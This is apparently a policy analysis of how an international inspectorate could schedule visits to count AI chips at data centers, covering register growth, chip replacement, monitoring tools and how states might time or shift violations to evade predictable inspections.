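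The two also differ over how regular the gaps should be. If a unit has probability p of selection each year and the draws are independent, the time between selections has a variance of (1 − p)/p<sup>2</sup>, which in the illustration gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 years around the five-year average. Systematic selection spaces the selections as evenly as possible, so the variance is zero whenever 1/p is a whole number. Nedyalkova and colleagues say this is apparently the best way to share out the burden. For an inspectorate, however, it would make visits as predictable as they are under a fixed rotation.

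Anyone who has the permanent random numbers and knows how the interval moves can list every future visit. In the illustration, where the interval moves by 0.2 a year, keeping the numbers secret hides only the year of a site's first visit, because later visits follow every five years whatever the site's number is. A state that sees all the inspections on its territory can work out the whole order by the end of the first cycle. New random numbers do not help if the order stays the same, as it does in two versions of the Dutch method that generate new numbers after every draw.

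The gain in precision from overlap depends on honest respondents too. A survey can use the people it interviews to represent the rest because the rest don't change their behavior in response to being left out. If a state knows which 80 sites are in an inspection panel, it can put its extra chips in the other 320. The estimate of change would then miss those chips, but its standard error would still be about 89 chips per site.

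## When should new, enlarged and closing sites be visited?

The schedules described so far assume that the register stays the same, but operators are opening and enlarging AI data centers so quickly that the register would change every month. New and enlarged sites hold chips that no inspector has seen, and a closing site releases chips that could go anywhere. With a fixed visit budget, every visit to one of these sites delays a visit to another site.

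### How fast AI data centers are growing

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, its list had 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The list had 13 sites a year earlier, when Epoch AI launched it with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the increase came from Epoch AI finding more of the sites that already existed.

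Following the same sites over time is more informative. Globaia (2026), which charts Epoch AI's data, covers 86 sites. Their combined capacity rose from 5.3 gigawatts in September 2025 to 13.3 gigawatts in September 2026, and their computing power tripled, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100 chips to 13.9 million. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, the monthly totals include interpolated values for months when nobody observed a site. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, so the data provide little evidence about growth there.

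A visiting schedule depends partly on whether growth comes from new sites or old ones. According to site-by-site estimates with dates that Epoch AI published in June 2026, more than 20 sites began operating in the year to that month and 13 older ones grew. About 48 percent of the added computing power came from the opening phases of new sites, 29 percent from later phases at those sites, and 23 percent from expansions of the older ones. The split is approximate because many of the dates could be several months off, but about half of the new computing power seems to have appeared at sites that were already running.

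The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and many keep growing after that. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity in November 2026 and should reach 1,925 by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If inspectors visited every five years, as in the illustration, a site could open and double in size before they first saw it.

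The growth rate of a register of AI sites is harder to estimate. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so its data overstate the share of new ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), a tally of the same data from November, shows 76 sites in operation and 20 under construction. For data centers of every kind, ServerNews' *США являются лидерами в сфере развития ЦОД* gives 1,947 new projects against 9,019 data centers in operation, or about 22 percent, but for some of those projects the developer has only bought land. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* counts 831 sites under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts. Growth of 10 percent a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for a register of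 AI sites, and 30 percent is possible while the boom lasts.

### What growth does to the visit budget

In the illustration, suppose that the register of 400 sites grows by 10 percent a year, no site closes, and inspectors must visit every new site in its first year. Forty of the 80 annual visits then go to new sites. The other 40 cover the 400 existing sites, which wait ten years on average instead of five. At 20 percent growth, first visits take up all 80. At 30 percent there are 120 new sites, so inspectors cannot make all the first visits even if they never return to an old site.

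If the register has N sites, the visit budget is B and the growth rate is g, existing sites wait an average of

N / (B − gN) years.

The ten-year figure holds only for the first year. If growth continues at 10 percent and the budget stays at 80 visits a year, new sites will need 44 visits in the second year and 78 in the eighth, and from the ninth year there will be more new sites than visits. Over the first eight years, inspectors would have about 183 visits left for existing sites. Even if they used all of these on the original 400, more than half of the 400 would not be visited in that time.

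To keep the cycle at five years, the inspectorate has to make every first visit and return to each site five years after its last one. The number of visits in year t, V(t), is then

V(t) = new sites in year t + V(t − 5),

because every site that inspectors visited five years earlier is due again. The table shows the result for the illustration at 10 percent growth, starting from a steady 80 visits a year.

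| Year | Sites at start of year | First visits | Repeat visits | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 440 | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| 5 | 586 | 59 | 80 | 139 |
| 6 | 644 | 64 | 120 | 184 |
| 10 | 943 | 94 | 139 | 233 |

The visit budget has to rise by half at once, then slowly until the sixth year, when the sites first visited in year 1 are due for a second visit. Over the long run the budget grows as fast as the register, and its share of the sites listed at the start of the year settles at g / (1 − (1 + g)<sup>−5</sup>), where g is the register's annual growth rate. That share is about 26 percent at 10 percent growth and 41 percent at 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for a register that does not grow. If an agreement fixes the number of visits, the cycle will therefore lengthen as the register grows. Setting the budget as a share of the register would avoid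 this, but member states would have to accept a bill that grows with the industry.

### Where a new site joins the order

Without a first-visit rule, the inspectorate would add new sites to the existing order. Under the illustration's fixed rotation, a new site that joins the next yearly batch gets its first visit soon, but one that joins the batch inspectors have just finished waits almost five years. If the inspectorate assigns positions at random, the average wait is 2.5 years, and a fifth of new sites wait more than four years.

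In a shuffled cycle, a new site's wait for its first visit can approach ten years if it joins a batch that has already been visited early in one cycle and comes last in the next. The gap between two visits to the same site can be just as long.

Random positions also tend to bunch. Suppose a country opens five sites in the same year and each gets its own permanent random number, as in many business surveys. With the five batches in the illustration, there is a 33 percent chance that none of the new sites falls in the next batch, and only a 4 percent chance that each batch gets one.

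Statisticians call the units that join a list births and those that leave it deaths. Ernst, Valliant and Casady, in *Permanent and Collected Random Number Sampling*, compare two methods of handling them. With permanent random numbers, each birth gets a number independently of the others. The other method spaces the numbers evenly. For the five new sites, the inspectorate would put them in random order and draw one random starting point between 0 and 0.2, say 0.13. The sites would then get the numbers 0.13, 0.33, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.93. Each site could still get any number between 0 and 1, but each of the five yearly batches would get exactly one new site.

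Ernst and colleagues think the ideal sample for either method contains new and continuing units in proportion to their numbers. They show when particular schemes come close to this and discuss important cases where the two methods cover new units quite differently.

Proportional coverage suits a survey because each sampled unit also represents others like it. In the illustration, 40 of the 440 sites on the register are new, so a proportional sample of 80 would include about seven of them. Spacing visits evenly would give the inspectorate a steady workload, but some new sites would wait almost five years for a visit, and until then the inspectorate would rely solely on what the state said was in them.

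### A mandatory first visit

The alternative is to visit every new site within a fixed time, whatever its place in the order. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, a group that includes ingredients for chemical weapons with some legitimate industrial uses. A plant whose output exceeds a set amount receives an initial inspection within one year of its first declaration, and inspectors may return later, according to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

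The thresholds for inspection are ten times those for declaration. For the chemical with the lowest limits, a plant must declare itself if it handles more than 1 kilogram a year, but it gets an initial inspection only if it handles more than 10 kilograms. An agreement on AI chips could similarly list small sites on the register and reserve mandatory first visits for large ones. In the illustration at 10 percent growth, suppose half of the 40 new sites exceed the higher threshold. Their first visits take up 20 visits, and the other 20 sites join the rotation. The remaining 60 visits a year then have to cover 420 sites, which takes seven years instead of ten.

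The convention also requires states to declare plants' expected activities for the next year before 1 November, and any later additions at least five days before the work begins. If data center operators submitted similar forecasts, the inspectorate would know how many first visits to plan for.

Those forecasts would often be too early. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) cites research by Sightline Climate, which expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due to open in 2026. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were late. The cloud company CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, was due to start operating in the first half of 2025, but by late August it had no cooling units or backup generators, according to satellite observations reproduced by Globaia. If the one-year limit runs from the first declaration, inspectors could arrive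 while a site is still under construction and has no chips to count.

It would make more sense to count from the arrival of the first chips. Operators would then have a reason to report that date late, but the inspectorate could check it from outside. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if there is still no sign of cooling or power equipment. The inspectorate could use the same signs to question an operator who claimed that a finished building was empty.

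States must give the International Atomic Energy Agency the design of a new nuclear facility before nuclear material arrives, and inspectors can check the building against that design during construction. Baker and colleagues apply the idea to data centers. During construction, inspectors can see where the power lines and network cables run, and look for a hall missing from the drawings. They can also estimate how many chips the building could support, since its power and cooling limit the number.

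A site in Melbourne shows why that estimate would be useful. The operator, Firmus, had announced 18,400 chips there, and by May 2026 satellite images showed 53 chillers, which Epoch AI's analysts judged to be more than enough to cool them. The extra cooling may well be for other tenants or later growth, but inspectors who knew about it could ask what it was for.

Design verification cannot replace the first chip count, because it happens before the chips are installed. In the illustration with 10 percent growth, one design visit and one chip count at each of the 40 new sites would use all 80 visits. The inspectorate could probably make design visits only to the largest sites, unless it inspected some buildings through drawings and photographs.

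Even a well-timed chip count can soon be out of date, because many sites open in stages. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had computing power equivalent to about 130,000 H100s when it opened in September 2025. Epoch AI put it at about a million in November 2026, roughly eight times as much.

### What counts as new

Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center, using less than 10 kilometers apart as a rule of thumb. If a register used the same definition, an operator could put up a building beside an inspected one and the site would still count as visited. The inspectorate could avoid this by keeping one entry per site but recording the last visit to each building. A building without a recorded visit would then be due a first visit, even if inspectors had visited the one beside it a month earlier.

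An expansion inside a building that inspectors have already seen needs a different rule. A visit could fall due when a site's declared computing power reaches twice what inspectors last saw. At Abilene, that would have meant two visits between September 2025 and November 2026, at about 260,000 and 520,000 H100-equivalents. Visiting after every expansion would use up the budget several times over if the illustration's 400 sites grew like those in the June 2026 data, where 13 of the roughly 16 sites already running a year earlier had grown. The rule should measure computing power rather than floor space, since operators can also enlarge a site by replacing its chips. If an operator fails to declare the growth, inspectors would visit the site only at its ordinary turn.

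When a site changes operator, the staff and records may change while the building and chips stay the same. The inspectorate could ask the outgoing and incoming operators to sign the same inventory, and send inspectors if the two disagreed. In other cases, the change creates a separate site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and the June data list that expansion as its own site, with Microsoft as the user. It might count as an enlargement of the original site in a register organized by location, but would count as new in one organized by user. The inspectorate would be safer treating it as new, because nobody has counted the chips there.

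Some buildings hold chips from several companies. SpaceXAI keeps about 12,400 chips in a building in Atlanta that it shares with other tenants, according to Globaia. If inspectors enter only SpaceXAI's halls, the register should list those halls rather than record the whole building as visited.

Operators can also merge two declarations or split one. Ofsted missed few deadlines, and most of those involved schools it had wrongly treated as new after they grew or merged. An inspectorate for data centers could make the opposite mistake and let an unvisited building inherit the visit date of the site it joins. A merged site should keep the older of the two dates, and still count as unvisited if inspectors have never seen one of its parts. After a split, both parts should keep the original date. If either part is too small to require a declaration, it should stay on the register until inspectors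 have seen it. Otherwise an operator could remove a large site from the register by dividing it on paper.

### Why closing sites need a last visit

A closed data center may still be full of chips, which are valuable and easy to move. Closed businesses need little attention in a business survey because they have no more figures to report. If the inspectorate removes a closed data center from its list without a visit, an operator who has already sold some of the chips illegally can avoid discovery by closing the site before its next inspection. A state could also declare a site closed and keep it running.

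Inspectors therefore need to make the last visit before the chips leave. They count the chips and check serial numbers as usual, and also get a list of where each chip will go. The inspectorate closes the entry only when every chip has arrived at its destination or there is good evidence that it was destroyed. Suppose a site in the illustration closes with 5,000 chips. If 3,000 arrive at another declared site, 1,500 reach a licensed buyer abroad and a recycler destroys 400 in front of witnesses, 100 chips are missing and the entry stays open.

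The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice of chip movements. That is enough time for a last visit only if the inspectorate keeps some inspectors free instead of scheduling all its visits at the start of the year.

Closures also mean that growth requires more visits than the net increase in sites suggests. Suppose the illustration's register grows from 400 sites to 440 in a year when 20 sites close. Operators must have opened 60 new sites, so 60 first visits and 20 last visits use the entire budget of 80. If all of a small site's chips are going to one declared site, the inspectorate could skip the last visit and count the chips on arrival. It would have to seal the shipment or read the serial numbers remotely before departure, because a count on arrival cannot reveal chips that the old site had but never declared.

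## How quickly does chip replacement make a count out of date?

Data center buildings outlast the chips inside them. From its 2027 fiscal year, Microsoft spreads the cost of its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, according to CFO Dive, but it writes off servers within six. One building could therefore hold four or more successive sets of chips. How soon a count goes out of date depends on how long chips stay where inspectors saw them. The best-known figures on chip lives come from company accounts, which measure how long companies take to write off the cost of chips rather than how long the chips stay in place.

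### Useful life in company accounts

Companies spread the cost of a server over its useful life, the number of years they expect to use it. Microsoft gives two to six years for servers and network equipment in its annual report for the year to June 2026. Amazon (2026) gives five to six years in its accounts for 2025. Meta uses 5.5 years for most of its servers, according to Hudson Labs, and Alphabet uses roughly five or six, according to Fortune (2026).

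Companies have both lengthened and shortened these estimates. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate, which reduced its 2025 depreciation, the yearly expense that results from spreading the cost, by $2.92 billion. The same month, Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five for some equipment because AI technology was developing faster. Most of the figures cover servers of every kind. Calcalist reports that Meta uses seven years for some servers that don't run AI, so a company-wide figure is weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

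Critics think the estimates are too long and inflate reported profits. They usually put chip life at three years, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that software updates have raised the service life of its chips from about four years to eight or more, according to iXBT's *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, so it benefits if buyers believe this.

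Rajgopal points out that a company's accounting can be wrong even if its old chips still work, because a chip might run for eight years but earn most of its money in the first three. Investors care about the earnings, but an inspectorate has to keep track of the chip for as long as it can compute, even if the company wrote off its cost years earlier.

### How long chips stay in service

Chips seem to last longer physically than most accounts assume. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud withdrew its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Both periods run from the model's launch, so chips bought later were in service for less time. At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, chips do intensive work for five to six years and then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the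 Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

Few chips leave a data center because they break. At Delta, an American research cluster, technicians replaced 0.36 percent of A100 chips and 0.82 percent of H100s a year, by Zeoli's figures. The H100 rate rests on only two replacements in about five months. Even at that rate, 96 percent of the original chips would still be in place after five years.

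Much higher failure rates have been published, but they measure events other than chip replacement. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days while it trained a model on 16,384 H100s. That is about 9 percent a year, but Zeoli notes that most memory errors need only a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. The total stays the same whether the vendor returns the same chip or sends a substitute, but a substitute makes one serial number on the register wrong.

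Failures also give operators a reason to keep extra equipment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error records at Delta, that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent more hardware than their work requires. A site that needs 10,000 chips would then need another 500 to 2,000. Some of these may be in a storeroom, so inspectors need to count there as well as in the racks.

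Operators replace chips mostly because newer ones are much better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of Nvidia's data center chips in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, an operator who replaced 10,000 leading chips with the same number of leading chips released five years later would have about 11 times the computing power. The register would still show 10,000 chips, so the entry has to include the chip model as well as the count.

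There is less evidence about what happens to old chips, but it suggests that operators keep many of them. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes an October 2026 interview in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would probably keep using chips after writing them off, and that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was scarce. Feeley adds that owners can move old chips to inference (running finished AI models) or rent them out. None of this shows how many chips operators sell or scrap. But if old chips keep their value, buyers who cannot get them legally will also want them, so the inspectorate should not assume that a retired chip has gone to a recycler.

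### How much of an old count still holds

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips at a site in the illustration, and the operator then replaces a share q of the site's chips each year, chosen at random. After t years, a share (1 − q)<sup>t</sup> of the counted chips remains. If q is a quarter, chips stay four years on average, and 42 percent of the counted chips (about 4,200) remain after three years and 24 percent (about 2,400) after five.

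The dispute over how long chips last affects this result less than one might expect. If chips stay for three years on average, 13 percent of those counted remain after five years. If they stay for 5.5 years, 37 percent remain. Even with an average stay of eight years, which Huang's claim would allow, only 51 percent remain.

Assuming random replacement also probably overstates how many counted chips remain, because an operator is more likely to remove the oldest chips first. If a site starts with equal numbers of chips from each of the last four years and replaces the oldest quarter every year, none of the counted chips is left after four years. If the operator replaces every chip in a hall at once, the count stays accurate until that date, after which none of the counted chips is left.

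Growth further lowers the share of a site's chips that were in the original count. If the site doubles to 20,000 chips over the five years while the operator replaces a random quarter of the chips each year, about 2,400 of the original chips remain. That is 24 percent of the old count but 12 percent of the chips now in the building.

Share of the chips now installed that inspectors saw at their last visit, for a site in the illustration:

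| Years since the count | A random quarter replaced each year | The oldest quarter replaced each year | The whole hall replaced after four years | A random quarter replaced each year, and the site doubles in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 65% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 100% | 43% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% | 100% | 28% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Inspectors can therefore visit every building in a cycle and still not have seen most of the installed chips. Suppose all 400 sites in the illustration are the same size, replace a random quarter of their chips each year and double their chip count every five years. Under a five-year fixed rotation, inspectors would at any time have seen about 41 percent of the installed chips. The other 59 percent would be on the register only because operators had reported them. A shuffled cycle can do worse at individual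 sites because it allows gaps of nine years between visits. After nine years, only 8 percent of the counted chips would remain, even without growth.

Company accounts suggest that such growth is realistic for now. The original cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software rose from $132.8 billion in June 2025 to $215.9 billion a year later. At least 38 percent of the June 2026 total, by cost, must therefore have been less than a year old, and a perfect count in June 2025 would have missed it.

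Some chips come and go without any inspector seeing them. At the 10,000-chip site that stays the same size, 12,500 chips leave in the five years between visits. About 7,600 of them were in the original count. The other 4,900 arrived after one visit and left before the next, so comparing the two counts would not reveal them. If the operator never reported them, they would not be in the register either.

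### Returning sooner

A shorter cycle raises the share of chips that inspectors have seen, but it requires many more visits each year. The table uses the illustration's 400 sites under a fixed rotation, with a random quarter of the chips replaced each year.

| Cycle | Visits a year | Average share of installed chips seen, sites stay the same size | Average share seen, sites double every five years |
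|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 80 | 53% | 41% |
| Three years | 133 | 67% | 56% |
| Two years | 200 | 76% | 67% |
| One year | 400 | 87% | 81% |

Most of the gain comes from moving to a two-year cycle, which already takes two and a half times the original budget. A yearly cycle doubles that budget and adds 11 to 14 percentage points. The one strong advantage of a shorter cycle over the alternatives is that it works even if the operator doesn't report that chips have changed.

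### Visits after a declared refresh

Inspectors can get more from each visit by timing it to follow a chip refresh. Suppose every site in the illustration replaces all its chips every five years, with the refreshes spread evenly over time. A fixed five-year rotation will reach some sites just after a refresh and others just before, so on average a count stays accurate for half the time until the next visit. If inspectors instead visit soon after each refresh, they still make 80 visits a year, but at almost any time they will have seen nearly all the installed chips.

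That leaves no visits for new or suspicious sites, and the number of visits now depends on how often operators buy chips. If they refreshed every four years, the inspectorate would need 100 visits a year. Gradual replacement would require more. If a visit falls due once half the counted chips have been replaced, a site that replaces a random quarter of its chips each year would need a visit about every 2.4 years, or 166 visits a year across the illustration's register. The inspectorate should add up replacements since its last count. Otherwise an operator could stay below the threshold by splitting one large refresh into several small ones.

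The rule for enlarged sites, which requires a visit whenever computing power doubles, would also catch most full chip replacements. It would miss an operator who swapped chips for others of the same model, perhaps because the originals had gone to a forbidden buyer.

The best time to visit is after the new chips arrive and before the old ones leave. Inspectors can then check both sets in one trip and record where the old chips are going. The 14 days' notice of chip movements in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow this if the operator gave it before the old chips left.

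An operator with something to hide might not declare the refresh, so the inspectorate needs a second source of information. Scher and Thiergart propose that every chip sale require a registry update with the new owner and location, and that companies document transfers along the supply chain. If a seller reported a delivery that the data center did not, the inspectorate would have a reason to visit. This would work well for new chips, which come from few manufacturers, and less well for second-hand ones. The operator would also have considerable control over the date of any visit triggered by an honest declaration, and could use the time to bring in chips to satisfy the inspector. The inspectorate would therefore still need to set a maximum gap between visits and make some visits that the operator did not trigger.

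### Monitored entrances, cameras and seals

Continuous records could keep an old count up to date between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest them for cases where routine inspections would be too infrequent to detect the movement of chips. After a full count, the inspectorate would record every chip that enters or leaves:

chips now = chips counted + arrivals − departures.

In the illustration, a complete record for the 10,000-chip site that stays the same size would show 12,500 arrivals and 12,500 departures over five years, including the 4,900 chips that came and went between visits. On the next visit, inspectors could compare a random sample of chips from the racks with the updated list instead of counting every chip again.

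One way to make such a record is to send everything that enters or leaves through a few entrances monitored by both sides to the agreement. Scher and Thiergart cite a precedent in START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think data centers' existing fences and cameras are probably sufficient if both sides can watch them, and that such a system could be ready within two years.

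Monitored entrances can show that a crate arrived or left, but someone has to open or scan the crate to know which chips are in it. A false serial number could enter the record as easily as a true one. If inspectors missed a hall of undeclared chips in the first count, monitoring the entrances would not reveal those chips while they stayed inside. The record also does not show what the chips compute.

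Cameras inside the halls show what happens to chips after they come through the entrance. Data centers already use cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would more likely install their own and aim them at the chips. Inspectors could then see someone add or remove a server, tamper with a chip, or change the cables between chips. Cameras are unlikely to reveal whether a chip is genuine, and they cover only the rooms where they are installed. A camera outage during a refresh would be especially damaging, because operators could replace thousands of chips in a few days.

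An intact tamper-evident seal on a server is evidence that nobody has opened it since the last visit. If the seal is broken, inspectors know that someone opened the server but not what they did inside. Seals detect tampering but don't prevent it, so Scher and Thiergart say seals need to be backed by enforcement. Baker and colleagues also want tamper-proof server enclosures, but list designing and manufacturing them as work still to be done.

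Ordinary repairs would make broken seals hard to interpret. At IBM's hardware failure rate, technicians at a site with 1,000 sealed servers would break 20 to 50 seals a month for repairs alone, if each failure meant opening a different server. The inspectorate would need a procedure for these repairs, such as filming them and applying a numbered replacement seal. Inspectors also couldn't use seals to detect servers that the operator never presented for sealing.

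Power meters also provide a continuous record. Inspectors can estimate how much power the declared chips should draw and look for an excess that might come from undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart note that this is difficult when a site has both older and newer chips, since the newer ones are more energy-efficient. Replacing only some of a site's chips creates this mixture, so the meters are least useful when the list of chips is changing.

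Entrances and cameras are most useful at large sites where chips change often. Small sites may be cheaper to visit after each declared refresh. The inspectorate should keep some visits in reserve for both, because a camera outage or an unexplained broken seal can mean recounting a whole hall.

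## What can a state do once it knows a site has been inspected?

Inspectors cannot hide a visit from the state that hosts them. After a visit, the state knows something about when they will return, and it can use this to choose where and when to break the rules. Schedules that visit every site equally often can therefore give very different protection, depending on how predictable the return visits are.

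### Violations that begin just after a visit

Suppose an operator in the illustration wants to lend 2,000 of its declared chips to a hidden facility for a year and then put them back. Inspectors will find chips missing only if they visit during that year. If the operator picks its starting date without regard to inspections, the chance of such a visit is 20 percent under all three schedules. If it starts just after a visit in year one of the five-year cycle, the chance is still 20 percent under independent draws. Under a fixed rotation or a shuffled cycle, the chance is zero, because inspectors won't return before year six.

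The table extends this to longer violations. It assumes that inspectors visit at the same time each year, so a two-year violation runs through the next two rounds of visits.

Chance of a visit during the violation, in the illustration:

| When the violation begins | Length (years) | Fixed rotation | Shuffled cycle | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a random time | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
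| At a random time | 2 | 40% | 39% | 36% |
| At a random time | 4 | 80% | 72% | 59% |
| Just after a visit in year one | 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Just after a visit in year one | 2 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Just after a visit in year one | 4 | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Just after a visit in year five | 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Just after a visit in year five | 2 | 0% | 40% | 36% |
| Just after a visit in year five | 4 | 0% | 80% | 59% |

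A fixed rotation is the best option against an operator that ignores the schedule, because inspectors never waste a visit on a site they have just seen, but it is the worst against one that waits for a visit before starting a violation. How much this matters depends on whether operators time their violations, which only field evidence can show.

A shuffled cycle protects a site poorly after a visit early in the cycle and well after a late one. An operator that starts a violation right after a visit, whichever year of the cycle that is, has on average a 4 percent chance of another visit within one year, 12 percent within two and 40 percent within four.

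Fixed rotation does limit how long a violation can last. If the operator keeps the chips away for five years after a visit in year one, inspectors are certain to return during that time under fixed rotation. The chance is 67 percent under independent draws and 20 percent under a shuffled cycle, where inspectors may not return until year ten.

Timing a violation around inspections helps an operator only if it can undo the violation before the next visit. Chips sold abroad permanently will still be missing then, so the schedule affects only how soon inspectors discover the loss. The operator can avoid discovery only by refilling the racks, perhaps with chips from another site.

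### What visits reveal about the other sites

With each visit in a shuffled cycle, the state also learns something about the sites inspectors have not yet reached. The table shows what the state can work out at the start of each year in the illustration.

| Year of the shuffled cycle | Sites safe until the next cycle | Chance of a visit this year at each other site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
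| 2 | 80 | 25% |
| 3 | 160 | 33% |
| 4 | 240 | 50% |
| 5 | 320 | 100% |

After year four, the state knows that in year five inspectors will visit 80 of the 400 sites and none of the other 320. It can tidy up those 80 and break the rules at any of the rest.

The main strength of a random sample is its roughly 90 percent chance of catching a state that cheats at ten of the 400 sites. A shuffled cycle loses that strength in year two, because the state can put all ten violations at sites that inspectors visited in year one, which reduces the chance to zero.

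Keeping the order of visits secret does not help, because the state needs to know only which of its sites have been visited, how long the cycle is and when it began. It sees the visits itself, and the agreement it signed would normally set out the rest. It does not need to know about visits in other countries, because the chance that an unvisited site will be inspected depends only on how many years of the cycle are left. If the inspectorate concealed the starting date, a second visit to any site would reveal that a new cycle had begun.

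An international inspectorate may also struggle to keep secrets, because it recruits from its member states. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, an Iraqi physicist served as an inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq gained a complete understanding of the agency's inspection procedures.

A state with many sites can gain even more by moving a violation from one to another. Suppose all 400 sites in the illustration are in one country, which keeps 2,000 undeclared chips at one of them. Inspectors make a visit every four or five days, and the chips take two weeks to move. When a new shuffled cycle begins, the state waits for the first visit and then moves the chips to the site that inspectors have just left. Inspectors make about four visits before the chips arrive, and each has a 1 in 400 chance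 of being at the hiding place. The state's risk is about 1 percent for the whole five years.

Independent draws can have the same weakness within a single year. If the inspectorate draws its 80 sites in January and visits each of them once, a site visited in February is safe for the rest of the year. The state would face a risk of about 5 percent over five years if it moved the chips once a year. The inspectorate can prevent this by drawing the site for each visit separately from the whole register, so that a site visited on Monday could be drawn again for Friday. The risk over five years is then 63 percent, wherever the state puts the chips. However, inspectors will sometimes visit a site twice in a year, which lowers each site's yearly chance of a visit from 20 to 18 percent.

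### When a state's yearly limit is used up

States might accept inspections only if the agreement limits how many can take place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites an arms treaty as a precedent for data centers. The treaty allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections, focused on counting specific hardware. A limit protects states from harassment, but it also means they know when inspections are over for the year.

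Suppose one state has 100 of the 400 sites in the illustration and the agreement allows 20 inspections a year on its territory. If inspectors make the twentieth visit at the end of September, they can't inspect any of the 100 sites again until January. This is true under every schedule, including independent draws, even though each site is still visited once every five years on average. Three months is more than enough time for a forbidden training run, since 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in little more than a day. The state could borrow chips from several sites in October and return them before inspections resume.

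The inspectorate can avoid this by saving one inspection for the last days of December. The state then cannot be sure that any site is safe from inspection, and the inspectorate loses at most one visit in 20. Alternatively, the limit could apply to any 12-month period. If inspectors spaced their visits evenly, a new one would become available about every 18 days. But if they made all 20 in the spring, the state would still be free of inspections until the following spring.

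The agreement must also settle which visits count toward the limit. If first visits count and the state opens ten new sites in a year, only ten inspections remain for the 100 older sites. If visits after a chip refresh count, operators could declare several small refreshes early in the year and use up the limit on buildings where they have nothing to hide. It would be safer to count only the visits that the inspectorate chooses, and not those that an operator's declaration triggers.

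Challenge inspections have a similar problem. The draft treaty caps them at 20 a year in each country, so a state could use them up by arousing suspicion at harmless sites. The risk would mostly be at undeclared facilities, since declared ones would be under continuous verification.

### How one stock of chips can pass two counts

Suppose two sites in the illustration each declare 10,000 chips, but the operator has sold half of the 20,000 to a forbidden buyer. Inspectors count 10,000 at site A in March. The operator then trucks those chips to site B, where inspectors count 10,000 in September, so both counts match the register.

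Under a fixed rotation, the operator could show the same chips at more sites. Five sites, one from each yearly batch, could share a single stock of 10,000 chips, which the operator would move once a year to the site due for inspection. Inspectors would count 50,000 chips in total. Independent draws make this much riskier because inspectors may find an empty site, but only if they arrive before the operator can move the chips there.

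Simultaneous visits address the problem directly, since a chip can't be in two buildings at once. How well they work depends on how much notice the state gets. If it has time to move chips between any of its sites, it can pass every inspection that day as long as the inspected sites together declare no more chips than it really has. If 10 percent of the declared chips were missing, inspectors would have to visit sites declaring more than 90 percent of the total on the same day to detect the shortfall. If the 400 sites in the illustration were in one state and equal in size, an inspectorate that makes 80 visits a year would need more than 360 teams that day.

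If inspectors give no notice, a single team is enough to catch an empty site. Simultaneous visits are therefore most useful when notice is short but not zero. With two days' notice, the state can bring in chips only from nearby sites, and inspectors could visit all of those neighboring sites at the same time.

Grouping the visits leaves longer periods without inspections. If the inspectorate made its 80 visits in eight evenly spaced rounds of ten, more than six weeks would pass between rounds. Choosing the dates at random would at least prevent the state from planning around them. A cheaper alternative would be to forbid all chip movements in the state from the moment of notice until the inspectors leave. Monitoring the entrances could show whether operators had obeyed.

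If the register lists the serial numbers at each site, an inspector at site B can identify a chip from site A by looking up its number, even if the two visits are months apart.

If the register holds only totals, inspectors can compare the numbers they read at the two sites. When they read 100 of the 10,000 chips at random on each visit, the chance that at least one number appears on both lists is

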